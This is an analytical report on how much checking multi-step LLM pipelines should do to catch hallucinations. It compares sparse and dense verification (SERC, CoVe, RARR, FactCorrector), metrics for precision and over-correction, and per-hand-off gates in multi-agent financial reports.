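# Verification density in multi-step LLM pipelines: factual accuracy, over-correction and cost

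## How multi-step systems check and correct their own answers

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that includes some false or unsupported statements, which researchers call hallucinations. One common remedy leaves the model unchanged but has the system draft an answer, check it for hallucinations, and rewrite it before anyone reads it. A pipeline is a system that produces its output through several model calls, with later calls working on the results of earlier ones. The verifier is the model or program in the pipeline that judges whether a statement is correct or supported.

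Checking adds expense and delay, and verifiers make mistakes, some of which end up in the final answer. Pipeline designers therefore have to decide how much checking to do, which this report calls verification density. Some researchers argue for checking sparsely and others for checking at every step. Still others hold that more checks help little unless the verifier is independent of the model that wrote the draft.

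### From draft to rewrite

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SERC* in which a user asks for a biography and the model's draft begins, "Josh Mansour is a cricket player known for his fast bowling skills." Mansour actually plays rugby league.

The pipeline first splits the draft into atomic claims, which are single factual statements that a verifier can check separately. The draft's sentence about Josh Mansour contains two, one about his sport and one about his bowling. *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that links answers about scholarly papers to their evidence, uses a prompt that requires each claim to make one indivisible assertion, be checkable, keep the meaning of the original text and make sense on its own. To meet the last requirement, "his fast bowling skills" has to become "Josh Mansour is known for fast bowling", because a search engine cannot tell whom "his" refers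 to.

The system then searches for evidence on the web or in a fixed collection of documents. Some systems run one search per claim, while Kim and colleagues write a single query for all the claims in a sentence. The checker in *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in longer conversations, runs a variable number of searches. After each search, a model assesses whether the evidence is sufficient and refines the query if it is not.

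The verifier then compares each claim with the search results and gives a verdict. The evidence lists Mansour as a rugby player, which contradicts the first claim. Many pipelines also have a verdict for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. How they treat these claims matters a good deal, because a lack of evidence can mean that the model invented something or only that the search was poor. Kim and colleagues delete them. Li and Flanigan (2024) keep them in *RAC*, a correction method designed to need only one search per answer, because deletion gave worse results in preliminary experiments.

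Finally, a model rewrites the text. In the Mansour example, it has to change more than the sport. Rugby has no fast bowling, so the corrected sentence praises Mansour's ball-carrying instead. Correcting claims one at a time can leave errors in the text. Kim and colleagues also report a draft that described the ornithologist Fernando da Costa Novaes as a footballer. With the step that checks for the right person switched off, the pipeline corrected his profession but kept the football career, producing "a Brazilian ornithologist and former attacking midfielder".

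In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer cardiology questions from memory in six or seven sentences. The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, cost roughly a twentieth as much. It split each answer into claims and judged each claim about the guidelines against the five most similar guideline passages. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims. The pipeline allowed up to three rounds, each a full cycle of checking and rewriting, and stopped early once the verifier refuted nothing. After the third round, it returned the answer even if the verifier still refuted some claims. A stricter design would add a gate there, a check that an output must pass before the system returns it or hands it to the next step. Gates that withhold answers lower the yield, which is the share of inputs for which the user gets an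 answer.

Some pipelines produce many intermediate texts, and errors can enter at any of them. GraphRAG, for example, extracts people, things and relationships from a document collection, summarises groups of them, drafts partial answers from the summaries and merges those into a final answer. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* treats such a process as a graph of texts and traces each claim in the final answer back through each stage towards the source documents. If it stops finding support at some stage, that indicates where the error probably entered. In one of its test sets, the average graph had 114,368 texts, so checking all of them would take a lot of computation.

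### Where the procedures came from

Most current designs build on a few papers from 2022 and 2023. The earliest, *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022), set the pattern of researching a finished text and then revising it. Its system prompts the language model PaLM three times for questions covering every aspect of a passage, and pools the questions to miss less. For each question, it retrieves five web pages and keeps the most relevant snippet. It then prompts the model to judge whether the passage and snippet imply the same answer. If they do not, it uses a separate prompt to edit the passage, changing as little as possible. The system applies the edits in sequence, each to the already edited text, and rejects very large ones.

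*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses no search. The same model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and criticisms kept in the prompt. The criticism has to be specific and name something to change. With GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, this improved dialogue, code and several other kinds of writing, but it barely improved mathematics, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models could not detect whether there was an error to fix, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Gains rose to five points or more when an outside source could identify wrong answers. This was an early sign that models struggle to correct their own reasoning, as later work found.

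Chain-of-Verification, or CoVe, also relies on a single model, but changes what that model sees while it checks. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, laid out four steps:

1. Draft an answer.
2. Write questions that would test the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Write a final answer in the light of the results.

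In the simplest version of Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), a single prompt has the model plan the verification questions and answer them with the draft in view, and the model tends to repeat its own mistakes. The "factored" version answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft. The "factor+revise" version adds another prompt for each question to compare the new answer with the draft. Asking the same model twice can help because models often answer separate questions more accurately than they write longer answers. When Llama 65B listed people of a given profession born in a given city, about 17% of the names were right, yet it answered about 70% of the individual questions about those names correctly. The model still cannot check facts it has not learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*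 (2026) objects that CoVe may therefore confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data, and adds retrieval.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measures factual accuracy but does not correct errors. The researchers had people break machine-written biographies into atomic claims and label each one against Wikipedia, then built an automatic version whose scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 claims in 7.9 sentences, and about 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, which is a reason to grade individual claims rather than whole sentences. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) still follows the same sequence of splitting text into claims, retrieving evidence and judging each claim, though for part of its work it uses a verifier with a third label, "not known".

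### Coverage, rounds and votes

"More verification" can mean greater coverage, more rounds or more votes, and these differ in cost. Coverage describes the share of claims or steps that a pipeline checks and how many of them share one evidence search. Rounds are repetitions of the whole cycle of checking and correcting. Votes are separate verdicts on the same claim or answer.

Take a biography of 24 claims, about what Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced for Kim and colleagues, who made density itself an experimental variable. Suppose the pipeline needs one call to write the draft and then, in every round, one call to split the text, one call per verdict and one call to rewrite. With *n* claims, a share *c* of them checked, *v* votes on each, *g* claims to a search and *r* rounds, the totals are

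$$\text{model calls} = 1 + r\,(2 + c\,n\,v), \qquad \text{searches} = \frac{r\,c\,n}{g}$$

| Setting, for 24 claims | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim, own search, one vote, one round | 27 | 24 |
| Half of the claims | 15 | 12 |
| Every claim, three claims to a search | 27 | 8 |
| Three rounds | 79 | 72 |
| Three votes on each claim | 75 | 24 |
| Three rounds with three votes | 223 | 72 |

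These calculations assume that every round runs and that the number of claims stays the same, neither of which is guaranteed. They still show that "three times as much checking" is too vague a description. Three rounds and three votes need nearly the same number of model calls, but the rounds triple the searching and give the rewriter two more chances to improve or worsen the text. Voting leaves the text unchanged until all the verdicts have been collected.

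Published systems differ widely in how many searches they run to check an answer. By Li and Flanigan's count, RARR would need 24 searches for an eight-sentence answer with three questions per sentence. EVER, which corrects one sentence at a time, would also need 24. CRITIC, which runs three rounds of correction with one search in each, would need three, and RAC would need one.

The argument for majority voting is that a verifier's verdicts can change between identical runs. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.7 split the answers into claims, rerunning the same requests changed 10% to 14% of the verdicts and moved the overall rates by up to four points. A majority vote reduces this variation but doesn't catch errors that the verifier accepts every time. VeriTrail has a related setting, the number of consecutive "Not Fully Supported" verdicts needed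 to reject a claim. According to Microsoft, a low number saves checks, while a high one gives more confidence that a flagged claim is a hallucination. Each repeated check in VeriTrail examines texts from one stage further back, so the verdicts are less alike than repeated answers to an identical prompt would be.

### What the scores measure

Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that a reference source supports. For an answer *y* with the set of claims *A*, Min and colleagues write it as

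$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}[\text{the source supports } a]$$

and a model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it answers. The definition carries assumptions that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates: support is never debatable, the source does not conflict with itself, and every claim weighs the same. Mansour's sport counts for no more than a minor detail. Prompts that the model declines drop out altogether. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of them in the original study, which presumably helped its score.

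Min and colleagues warned that their measure does not account for how much information an answer contains. This is a serious gap for correction pipelines, which can raise precision by deleting true claims along with false ones. If a draft makes 20 claims and 15 are true, its precision is 75%. If the pipeline cuts the draft to five claims, all true, precision rises to 100%, but the reader loses ten true statements. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, makes the same point about models that raise their share of supported statements by dropping difficult ones.

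One repair is to add a recall term. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the usual form, in which *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* the number a reader could reasonably want:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,f\,R_K}{f + R_K}$$

With *K* at 15, the draft above scores 0.86 and the "perfect" short version 0.50. These scores depend heavily on *K*, but the gap also appears with real models. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5.

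The preservation rate compares the text before and after correction:

$$\text{preservation rate} = \frac{\text{claims after correction}}{\text{claims before correction}}$$

In the example, this score is 25%. A pipeline that removed only the five false claims would score 75%, so 100% is not always the ideal, and a count doesn't show whether the surviving claims are the original ones. Gao and colleagues measured preservation on the text itself. They divided the number of character edits by the original length and subtracted the result from one, with a minimum score of zero. They also had people judge whether the original intent survived. They recognized that without a preservation measure, an editor could score 100% on support by replacing the draft with a retrieved document.

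In its original tests, CoVe made answers more precise but also removed some correct content. When Llama 65B listed names and answered the verification questions in a separate prompt, its precision rose from 0.17 to 0.36. Wrong names per answer fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the second drop relatively small, but it is more than a third of the correct content. The loss was smaller for biographies, where factor+revise raised FActScore from 55.9 to 71.4 while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that supported claims fell from roughly 9.3 to 8.8 per biography and unsupported ones from 7.3 to 3.5, so unsupported claims made up most of the reduction.

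Verifiers need scores of their own. Treating a wrong claim as the thing to catch,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{wrong claims flagged}}{\text{all claims flagged}}, \quad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong claims flagged}}{\text{all wrong claims}}, \quad \text{specificity} = \frac{\text{right claims passed}}{\text{all right claims}}$$

A correct claim that the verifier flags is a false alarm. If 6 of 24 claims are wrong, and the verifier flags 4 of those 6 plus 4 correct ones, its precision is 50%, its recall 67% and its specificity 78%. If a better draft has only 3 wrong claims of the 24, the same verifier, at unchanged recall and specificity, catches 2 of them and raises between four and five false alarms, so its precision drops to about 30%. A verifier that is useful on a weak model's drafts can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a strong model's.

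Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires knowing about errors that nobody flagged. Masimov and colleagues define verifier precision in the same way, after manually auditing every flag. They could compute recall only over errors that at least one run of the pipeline had caught, so they had an expert review a sample of accepted claims to estimate how many errors every run had missed.

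False alarms cause harm when the rewriter acts on them. Over-correction means deleting, weakening or altering content that was correct before the correction step. For whole answers, it is measured by the break rate, the share of right answers that correction makes wrong. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers that correction makes right. Huang proposes both, as harm rate and repair rate, for paired tests of edits inside a model, and the same arithmetic applies here. If 60 of 100 answers start out right, a cautious pipeline that fixes 6 and breaks 1 gains five percentage points. A pipeline that fixes 20 and breaks 15 gains the same five points, but its break rate is 25% instead of under 2%.

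## The case for checking sparsely

Neighbouring claims in an answer usually concern the same person or event, so one good search can often settle several of them. A pipeline that searches separately for each claim retrieves and reads much of the same material again. Kim and colleagues argue that this repetition also raises the risk of over-correction, because the model has to reconcile many overlapping pieces of evidence and many separate corrections. Their system, SERC, sends one query per sentence. In their tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it used 46% fewer tokens than a version with one query per claim, and its biographies were more accurate and contained more facts.

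They took the idea from the codes that protect data in wireless and satellite transmission.

### Parity checks and sparse codes

A sender can protect a string of bits (0s and 1s) by adding one more bit, chosen to make the total number of 1s even. If the receiver counts an odd number of 1s, something changed on the way. This single parity check doesn't show which bit changed, and it misses the error if two bits changed. Low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which Robert Gallager devised in 1960, overcome these limits with many overlapping parity checks. Each check covers only a few bits, so it takes little computation. The codes are called "low-density" because the table that records which check covers which bit is mostly empty.

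Take a toy code with six bits and three rules:

- Bits 1, 2, 3 and 4 contain an even number of 1s.
- Bits 3, 4 and 6 contain an even number of 1s.
- Bits 1, 4 and 5 contain an even number of 1s.

The sender transmits 101011, which satisfies all three rules, but bits 1 and 4 arrive unreadable, so the receiver sees ?01?11. The first and third rules each involve both unknown bits, so they don't help yet. The second involves only one unknown, bit 4, which must be 0 because bits 3 and 6 are both 1. Bit 1 is then the only unknown in the first rule and must be 1, so the receiver recovers the message without asking for it again.

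When bits arrive altered instead of unreadable, the decoder works with probabilities. In a procedure called belief propagation, it updates its estimate of each bit from the checks that cover it, then updates the checks from the bits, and repeats. Practical codes are much longer than the toy one. In one setting of the satellite television standard DVB-S2, each block has 64,800 bits, a third of them parity bits, and either 3 or 13 checks cover each data bit.

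In Kim and colleagues' analogy, the ideal answer is the transmitted message, and the language model is a noisy channel that corrupts it with hallucinations. The atomic claims in the draft are the received bits, the evidence queries are the parity checks, and SERC is the decoder.

### How SERC works

SERC first checks that the draft is about the right subject. The model writes a draft from memory, and the system separately searches for the user's question. It then extracts the main subject from the draft and from the search results and judges whether they match. If they don't, SERC discards the draft and has the model write another from the search results. Kim and colleagues call this check the "entity firewall". It is meant for cases where the model has confused two people, since correcting claims one by one helps little when most of them describe somebody else. The output that still gave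 the ornithologist a football career came from a run without this check.

Next, SERC splits the draft into sentences and each sentence into atomic claims. For each sentence, the model writes one query meant to cover all its claims. The search service, Tavily, returns up to eight results. SERC truncates this material to 20,000 characters, and the model condenses it into a short evidence summary. The verifier then compares each claim with that summary and labels it supported, contradicted or not found.

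SERC leaves supported claims as they are and deletes those marked "not found". For contradicted claims, the model writes a correction from the evidence summary and updates other claims that depend on the corrected one, as with Josh Mansour's bowling.

The model then rebuilds the text sentence by sentence from the remaining claims. Each prompt includes the sentences already rebuilt but leaves out the original version of the current one, so that the model doesn't copy errors from it. A last prompt smooths the prose.

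An LDPC decoder repeats the checking and updating many times, but SERC makes a single pass because each repetition would need another series of slow model calls. Kim and colleagues justify the single pass by observing that a hallucinated claim mostly affects claims directly linked to it, so further passes would have little left to fix.

### The density experiment

To test density itself, Kim and colleagues built a version that checks each claim with its own query. They report results on 20 randomly selected biographies for two models from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Multiplying the FActScore by the number of facts gives a rough count of the supported ones, which precision alone doesn't show:

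$$\text{supported facts} \approx \text{average FActScore} \times \text{average number of facts}$$

The last two columns below come from this calculation.

| Model and version | Tokens | FActScore | Facts | Supported (estimate) | Unsupported (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, draft | – | 0.657 | 23.55 | 15.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, one query per claim | 72,634 | 0.700 | 14.50 | 10.2 | 4.3 |
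| Llama-3-8B, SERC | 39,492 | 0.857 | 18.53 | 15.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, draft | – | 0.505 | 21.25 | 10.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, one query per claim | 54,407 | 0.813 | 24.75 | 20.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SERC | 36,533 | 0.815 | 22.53 | 18.4 | 4.2 |

A product of two averages is only an approximation. For a biography with *n* facts and precision *f*, the true average is

$$\overline{f n} = \bar{f}\,\bar{n} + \operatorname{cov}(f, n)$$

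and the published averages don't include the covariance. Suppose one biography has 10 facts, 90% of them true, and another has 30 facts, half of them true. They contain 12 true facts on average, but the product of the averages is 14. If longer biographies are less accurate, the estimates in the table are somewhat too high. Differences of a fact or two therefore carry little weight.

The loss on Llama is larger than that. With one query per claim, the average biography lost about 5.3 supported facts and 3.7 unsupported ones. Supported facts made up 59% of the net loss and 66% of the draft, so deleting claims at random would have done only slightly worse. These net figures hide any false claims that the model turned into true ones, but they are hard to reconcile with a verifier that was mostly finding errors. SERC ended with about as many supported facts as the draft and a third as many unsupported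 ones. This is the paper's best evidence for sparse checking, because the denser version cost 84% more and did worse on every measure in the table.

With Qwen, by contrast, both versions nearly doubled the number of supported facts, and their FActScores were 0.2 points apart. The denser version kept about 1.8 more supported facts but used 17,874 more tokens, or roughly 10,000 for each additional fact. Kim and colleagues consider that disproportionate and describe the dense process as overly fragmented. They are probably right about the token use for most uses, but the Qwen results don't support the argument that dense checking damages answers.

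Llama may have been the only model to suffer because Qwen was better at working with many separate pieces of evidence. This is likelier than a difference in knowledge of the subject, since Qwen's drafts were less accurate than Llama's. Kim and colleagues attribute that lower accuracy to Qwen's emphasis on mathematics, code and languages other than English. A second ablation, which switched off SERC's searches, fits the evidence-handling explanation. Llama's biographies shrank from 25.15 facts to 17.40, and their FActScore fell from 0.683 to 0.670. By the same estimate, the number of supported facts fell by about a third, from 17.2 to 11.6, which is close to the proportion lost with one query per claim. Qwen lost no supported facts without searches, but its FActScore didn't improve either.

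Llama seems to have discarded correct claims whenever the evidence was missing or hard to use. SERC's rule of deleting a claim when a search finds nothing would make this worse. A query about one minor detail, such as which school somebody attended, may find nothing, while a query about the whole sentence may return a general biography that mentions the school. But a narrow query sometimes finds a detail that a broad one misses. The paper's tables don't give the number of "not found" verdicts for each version, which would show how much of the damage came from the deletion rule. If the rule caused most of the damage, keeping unverified claims might have fixed the dense version without changing its density.

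### Whether the two versions had the same test

The density experiment has a problem with its samples. Its SERC rows match Kim and colleagues' main results to the last digit, including Llama's token count, but its draft rows do not. Llama's drafts score 0.598 with 23.86 facts in the main results, 0.657 with 23.55 facts in the density experiment and 0.683 with 25.15 facts in the test without searches. Qwen's draft scores also vary across the three. SERC's reported preservation rate of 77.7% for Llama is 18.53 divided by the 23.86 facts in the main results. Dividing by the density experiment's 23.55 facts would give 78.7%.

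The most natural reading is that the researchers ran the dense version on the 20 biographies and copied SERC's row from the larger test. The two versions would then have corrected different sets of drafts. Comparing each version with the drafts that seem to belong to it avoids part of the problem:

| Change in estimated supported facts | One query per claim | SERC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5 to 10.2 (−34%) | 14.3 to 15.9 (+11%) |
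| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.7 to 20.1 (+87%) | 10.3 to 18.4 (+79%) |

The Llama finding is probably correct in direction, though it rests on 20 biographies and one model. The drafts were better in the smaller sample, which should have helped the dense version, and the gap of 15.7 FActScore points between the versions is larger than the 8.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring sets of drafts. The Qwen scores are too close to rank the two versions, so SERC's nominally higher score doesn't establish that it is more accurate.

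Two models from different families also can't establish a trend. If Qwen's better use of evidence reflects general ability, newer models should handle dense checking at least as well as Qwen does, and the only remaining reason to check sparsely would be the lower cost. Kim and colleagues' results neither confirm this nor rule it out.

### Only the searches are sparse

SERC reduces the number of searches and evidence summaries, but the verifier still judges every claim. If a biography has 24 claims in eight sentences, the dense version runs 24 searches and SERC runs eight, while both need 24 verdicts. The 33,142 tokens that SERC saved on Llama would then come to about 2,100 for each search avoided. At that rate, SERC's remaining eight searches would use about 17,000 tokens, leaving about 23,000 for drafting, splitting, judging, correcting and rewriting. Removing two-thirds of the searches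 would therefore save less than half of the tokens. In the terms used earlier, SERC has full coverage with several claims to a search, so the experiment doesn't test whether a pipeline can safely leave claims unchecked.

The coding analogy also fails for the term "density". An LDPC table is sparse when each check covers few bits. In the 24-claim example, SERC's table has eight rows, one per query, and 24 columns, one per claim. Each claim falls under one query, so 24 of the 192 cells are filled, or 12.5%. With one query per claim, 24 of 576 cells are filled, or 4.2%, so this "High-Density" version is actually sparser by the standard definition. SERC uses fewer checks that each cover more claims, which a programmer would call batching.

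More importantly, SERC's checks don't overlap. The toy receiver recovered bit 1 because bit 4 fell under more than one check. In SERC, each claim depends on one query, so no second query can reveal an error in the first. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) applies LDPC theory to systems of agents more formally and gives an example with overlapping checks. Three checks test different groups of steps in a four-step proof that 2*k* + 2*j* is even. The third step contains an arithmetic error, so the two checks that include it fail and the other passes, which helps to locate the error.

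The analogy with error-correcting codes is incomplete. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove results about the share of claims such a network will leave unresolved, but they assume that a verifier may fail to answer and never answers wrongly. Their theory excludes confident errors and correlated failures, and SERC is exposed to both. If a search returns pages about a namesake, the evidence summary misleads the verifier on every claim in the sentence. A separate query for each claim would at least spread that risk. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also point out that engineers design parity checks into a code, while the relations between claims are set by the task. A biography contains no parity bits, and most of its facts can't be worked out from the others. SERC's corrections come from the web, so their quality depends more on the search than on how the checks are arranged.

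The mathematical success of LDPC codes therefore gives no independent reason to expect sparse fact-checking to work, so the case for it has to rest on the measurements. None of this counts against SERC as a working system.

### Cheaper systems that keep more true facts

Kim and colleagues also compared SERC with other correction methods. The table gives their Llama-3-8B results on biographies, again with estimated counts. CoVe with search is Chain-of-Verification with access to the same outside information as SERC. Re-Ex is a 2024 method in which the model explains the errors in a text before revising it.

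| Method | Tokens | FActScore | Facts | Supported (estimate) | Unsupported (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | – | 0.598 | 23.86 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| CoVe with search | 21,994 | 0.727 | 17.70 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Re-Ex | 27,352 | 0.764 | 23.53 | 18.0 | 5.6 |
| RARR | 29,658 | 0.800 | 22.96 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| SERC | 39,492 | 0.857 | 18.53 | 15.9 | 2.7 |

SERC has the highest precision and the fewest unsupported facts, but RARR keeps about 2.5 more supported facts and uses a quarter fewer tokens. Kim and colleagues call SERC's higher token use a "Reliability Cost" and object that RARR often makes only surface-level edits. They also criticise Re-Ex for preserving too much. Re-Ex does leave about twice as many errors as SERC by these estimates, but its texts also contain two more true facts.

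The choice between SERC and RARR on Llama depends on how harmful a false claim is. SERC leaves about 1.9 fewer unsupported facts than RARR but also 2.5 fewer supported ones, so it is the better choice if removing one false claim is worth losing more than about 1.3 true ones. That condition is easily met in medicine or law, but perhaps not for a reader who wants a full biography and intends to check the important points anyway.

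SERC does better on Qwen, where it keeps about 18.4 supported facts and leaves 4.2 unsupported ones, compared with 16.2 and 5.0 for RARR. It also leads on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro as judges, SERC answered 80.0% correctly on Llama and 85.0% on Qwen, compared with 68.5% and 70.5% for RARR. Re-Ex was much closer, with 77.5% and 84.5%.

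Kim and colleagues emphasise that, on biographies, Llama with SERC outscored the larger Qwen with CoVe and search, 0.857 to 0.743. Llama's uncorrected drafts scored 11 points higher than Qwen's, which explains some of that lead.

In RARR, Gao and colleagues had their model ask questions about the passage as a whole, so the number of questions need not match the number of claims. The SERC paper nevertheless describes RARR as an exhaustive method that investigates every claim, which would make it dense checking. The more important difference from SERC is that RARR leaves a claim unchanged when evidence is missing.

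In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a passage states that a sleeper's nostrils switch every 45 minutes and that this prevents mucus from building up. The retrieved article gives an interval of about two hours. The edit changes the interval but keeps the explanation about mucus, which the quoted evidence doesn't mention. SERC would delete that explanation if its evidence summary didn't cover it. On Llama, where the drafts were 60% accurate, a rule that keeps unverified claims will retain many true statements along with some false ones. This could account for much of the difference in the table, regardless of how dense the checks are.

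### Other evidence on shared and extra searches

The premise that neighbouring claims share evidence has some support outside biographies. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for systems that write expert reports, 37.5% of the claims that needed an outside source had no citation of their own and relied on one given elsewhere in the report. Tracing each of these claims to the sentence with its citation worked better than collecting every citation nearby, which found up to 93% of the right sources but also many irrelevant ones. Sharing a search therefore requires some care in grouping claims, and sentence boundaries are a crude guide to which ones belong together.

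*DEER* also shows that batching can be cheap with a newer model. Its verifier, GPT-5-mini, checked claims in batches of 20 at a cost of $0.95 per 1,000 claims. Giving it four passages of evidence instead of two raised accuracy on human-labelled claims from 77.0% to 79.3% and the cost to $1.28, and the researchers kept the cheaper setting. People had marked 82 of the 100 claims as supported, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored higher. On a second set, which included claims the researchers had falsified, GPT-5-mini reached 88.5%. They tried batches of 10 and 20 but not single claims, so the results don't show how accuracy compares with checking claims one at a time.

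More searching for each claim may not help much either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared a single pass, which used about one model call per claim, with two longer procedures, one using 2.3 to 2.7 calls and the other 4.6. No method was consistently the most accurate. On 62 claims from FEVER 2.0, a dataset of statements to check against Wikipedia, the 4.6-call procedure found the complete evidence for three claims where the single pass had not, but missed it for one where the single pass had found it.

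The verdicts changed little when the evidence was less complete. On 66 claims from the original FEVER dataset, the single pass found complete evidence for 65 and judged 57 correctly when it searched a small, preselected store. When it searched a full snapshot of Wikipedia, it found complete evidence for 54 and judged 56 correctly. Partial evidence may often have been enough, or the model may have been able to judge the claims without any. Either explanation would support cheap searches on well-known subjects, but the second would give no reason to trust them on obscure ones.

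A pipeline can search for every claim and avoid the fragmentation that worries Kim and colleagues. *FactCorrector* retrieves evidence for each claim separately but links all the claims and evidence in one graph. A model estimates whether each piece of evidence supports or contradicts each claim, and whether pieces of evidence agree with one another. The system combines these estimates into a probability that each claim is true. A claim can depend on several sources, and a source can bear on several claims. One illustration has five claims, eight pieces of evidence and 19 links. This structure is closer to the overlapping checks of an LDPC code than SERC's one query per claim group is.

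When *FactCorrector* finds a false claim, it gives the rewriting model all the evidence connected to that claim and keeps a revision only if the estimated precision goes up. Its developers at IBM tested it with open models from the Granite, Llama, Mixtral and OpenAI families and report more reliable gains in factuality than with RAC and CRITIC on several datasets. They scored the results with FactReasoner, which had also guided the corrections, and this probably makes the system look better than it is. Still, the design separates how many searches to run from how much of the evidence the model considers at once when it corrects a claim, two choices that are tied together in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

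## The case for checking at every step

SERC, like most of the systems described so far, corrects a finished draft. When several agents (models with separate roles and instructions) work in turn, a check at the end may come too late, because later agents have already built on an early mistake. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates this with a report on Boeing. The first agent gives the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The second calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure. The third writes that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and points to disrupted supply chains. The fourth approves the analysis as well reasoned.

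A verifier with Boeing's accounts can look up the first figure. To check the growth rate, it has to find the previous year's figure and redo the calculation. The third agent's sentence also explains a cost increase whose size is wrong, and the verifier can't confirm or refute that explanation with any single number in the accounts. Singh and Pawar therefore argue for a gate at every hand-off, before the next agent reworks the text.

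### Detection falls as agents rework an error

Their pipeline has four agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini in the first experiment. A Researcher extracts figures from US company filings, an Analyst computes ratios and yearly changes, a Writer turns these into 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the result for consistency. Only the Researcher works from the filings. The tasks came from 140 questions in FinanceBench, a set of financial questions with known answers. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in total. It changed amounts of money and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

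Two checkers then examined each agent's text. GPT-4o had to flag anything suspicious without access to sources. A program compared the numbers in the text with FinanceBench's answers and evidence, and with the Researcher's original text.

| Text from | GPT-4o | Number matcher | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
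| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both rates fell most at the Analyst's step, where raw figures became calculations, and changed little at the Reviewer's step. In the final text, neither checker found 82 of the errors (23.7%). Both checkers missed about eight errors at the first stage, according to Singh and Pawar's table, although they state that every error was detectable there.

These rates probably overstate how often errors went undetected, because the denominator is always 346 even though a Writer with a 500-word limit leaves some figures out. In a later run without any checks, 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final reports. The paper gives no such count for this experiment, so an unknown share of the "undetected" errors may have been absent from the final reports.

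Singh and Pawar also tried four other models on the Researcher's text, again without sources. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All four were better at spotting wrong percentages than wrong amounts of money, since an altered amount can still be plausible for a large company. Singh and Pawar call this a structural ceiling and project that even Qwen3.5 would find only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final text. The ceiling applies to verifiers that judge by plausibility alone, so it wouldn't limit a final verifier with access to the filings.

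### Gates at every hand-off

In the placement experiment, Singh and Pawar ran three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash: one with no checks, one with a check after the Reviewer, and one with a gate at each of the three hand-offs. When a gate found a wrong figure, it added a note for the next agent with the value to use.

| Measure | No check | Final check | Gate at every hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
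| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without a planted error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Rated quality, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates removed most of the errors but didn't always restore the right value. In 87 of the 266 caught cases (32.7%), a later agent dropped the wrong figure without replacing it with the correct one. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score to these gaps. They also point out that the rater judged only internal consistency, so a consistent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a number missing.

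The quality loss may be smaller than it looks. The gated reports scored only 0.23 below the unchecked ones. The scores in the first two columns differ by 0.28, even though both columns describe effectively the same pipeline, since the final check could not change a report. Differences of this size could come from chance variation between runs, whereas the missing figures are a definite drawback.

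### Placement or the power to correct

Singh and Pawar conclude from the 42-point difference in surviving errors that timing matters more than the verification tool. But their final check could only report errors, while the gates could trigger corrections. The corrections, rather than the timing, could therefore account for much of the difference.

A fairer test would compare the gates with sending the finished report back to the Writer with the correct values attached. Many errors could have been sent back this way, since the number matcher in the first experiment still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's text. Late correction would probably do somewhat worse than early correction, because the Writer would also have to fix every growth rate and explanation based on a wrong figure. The experiment did not measure how much worse.

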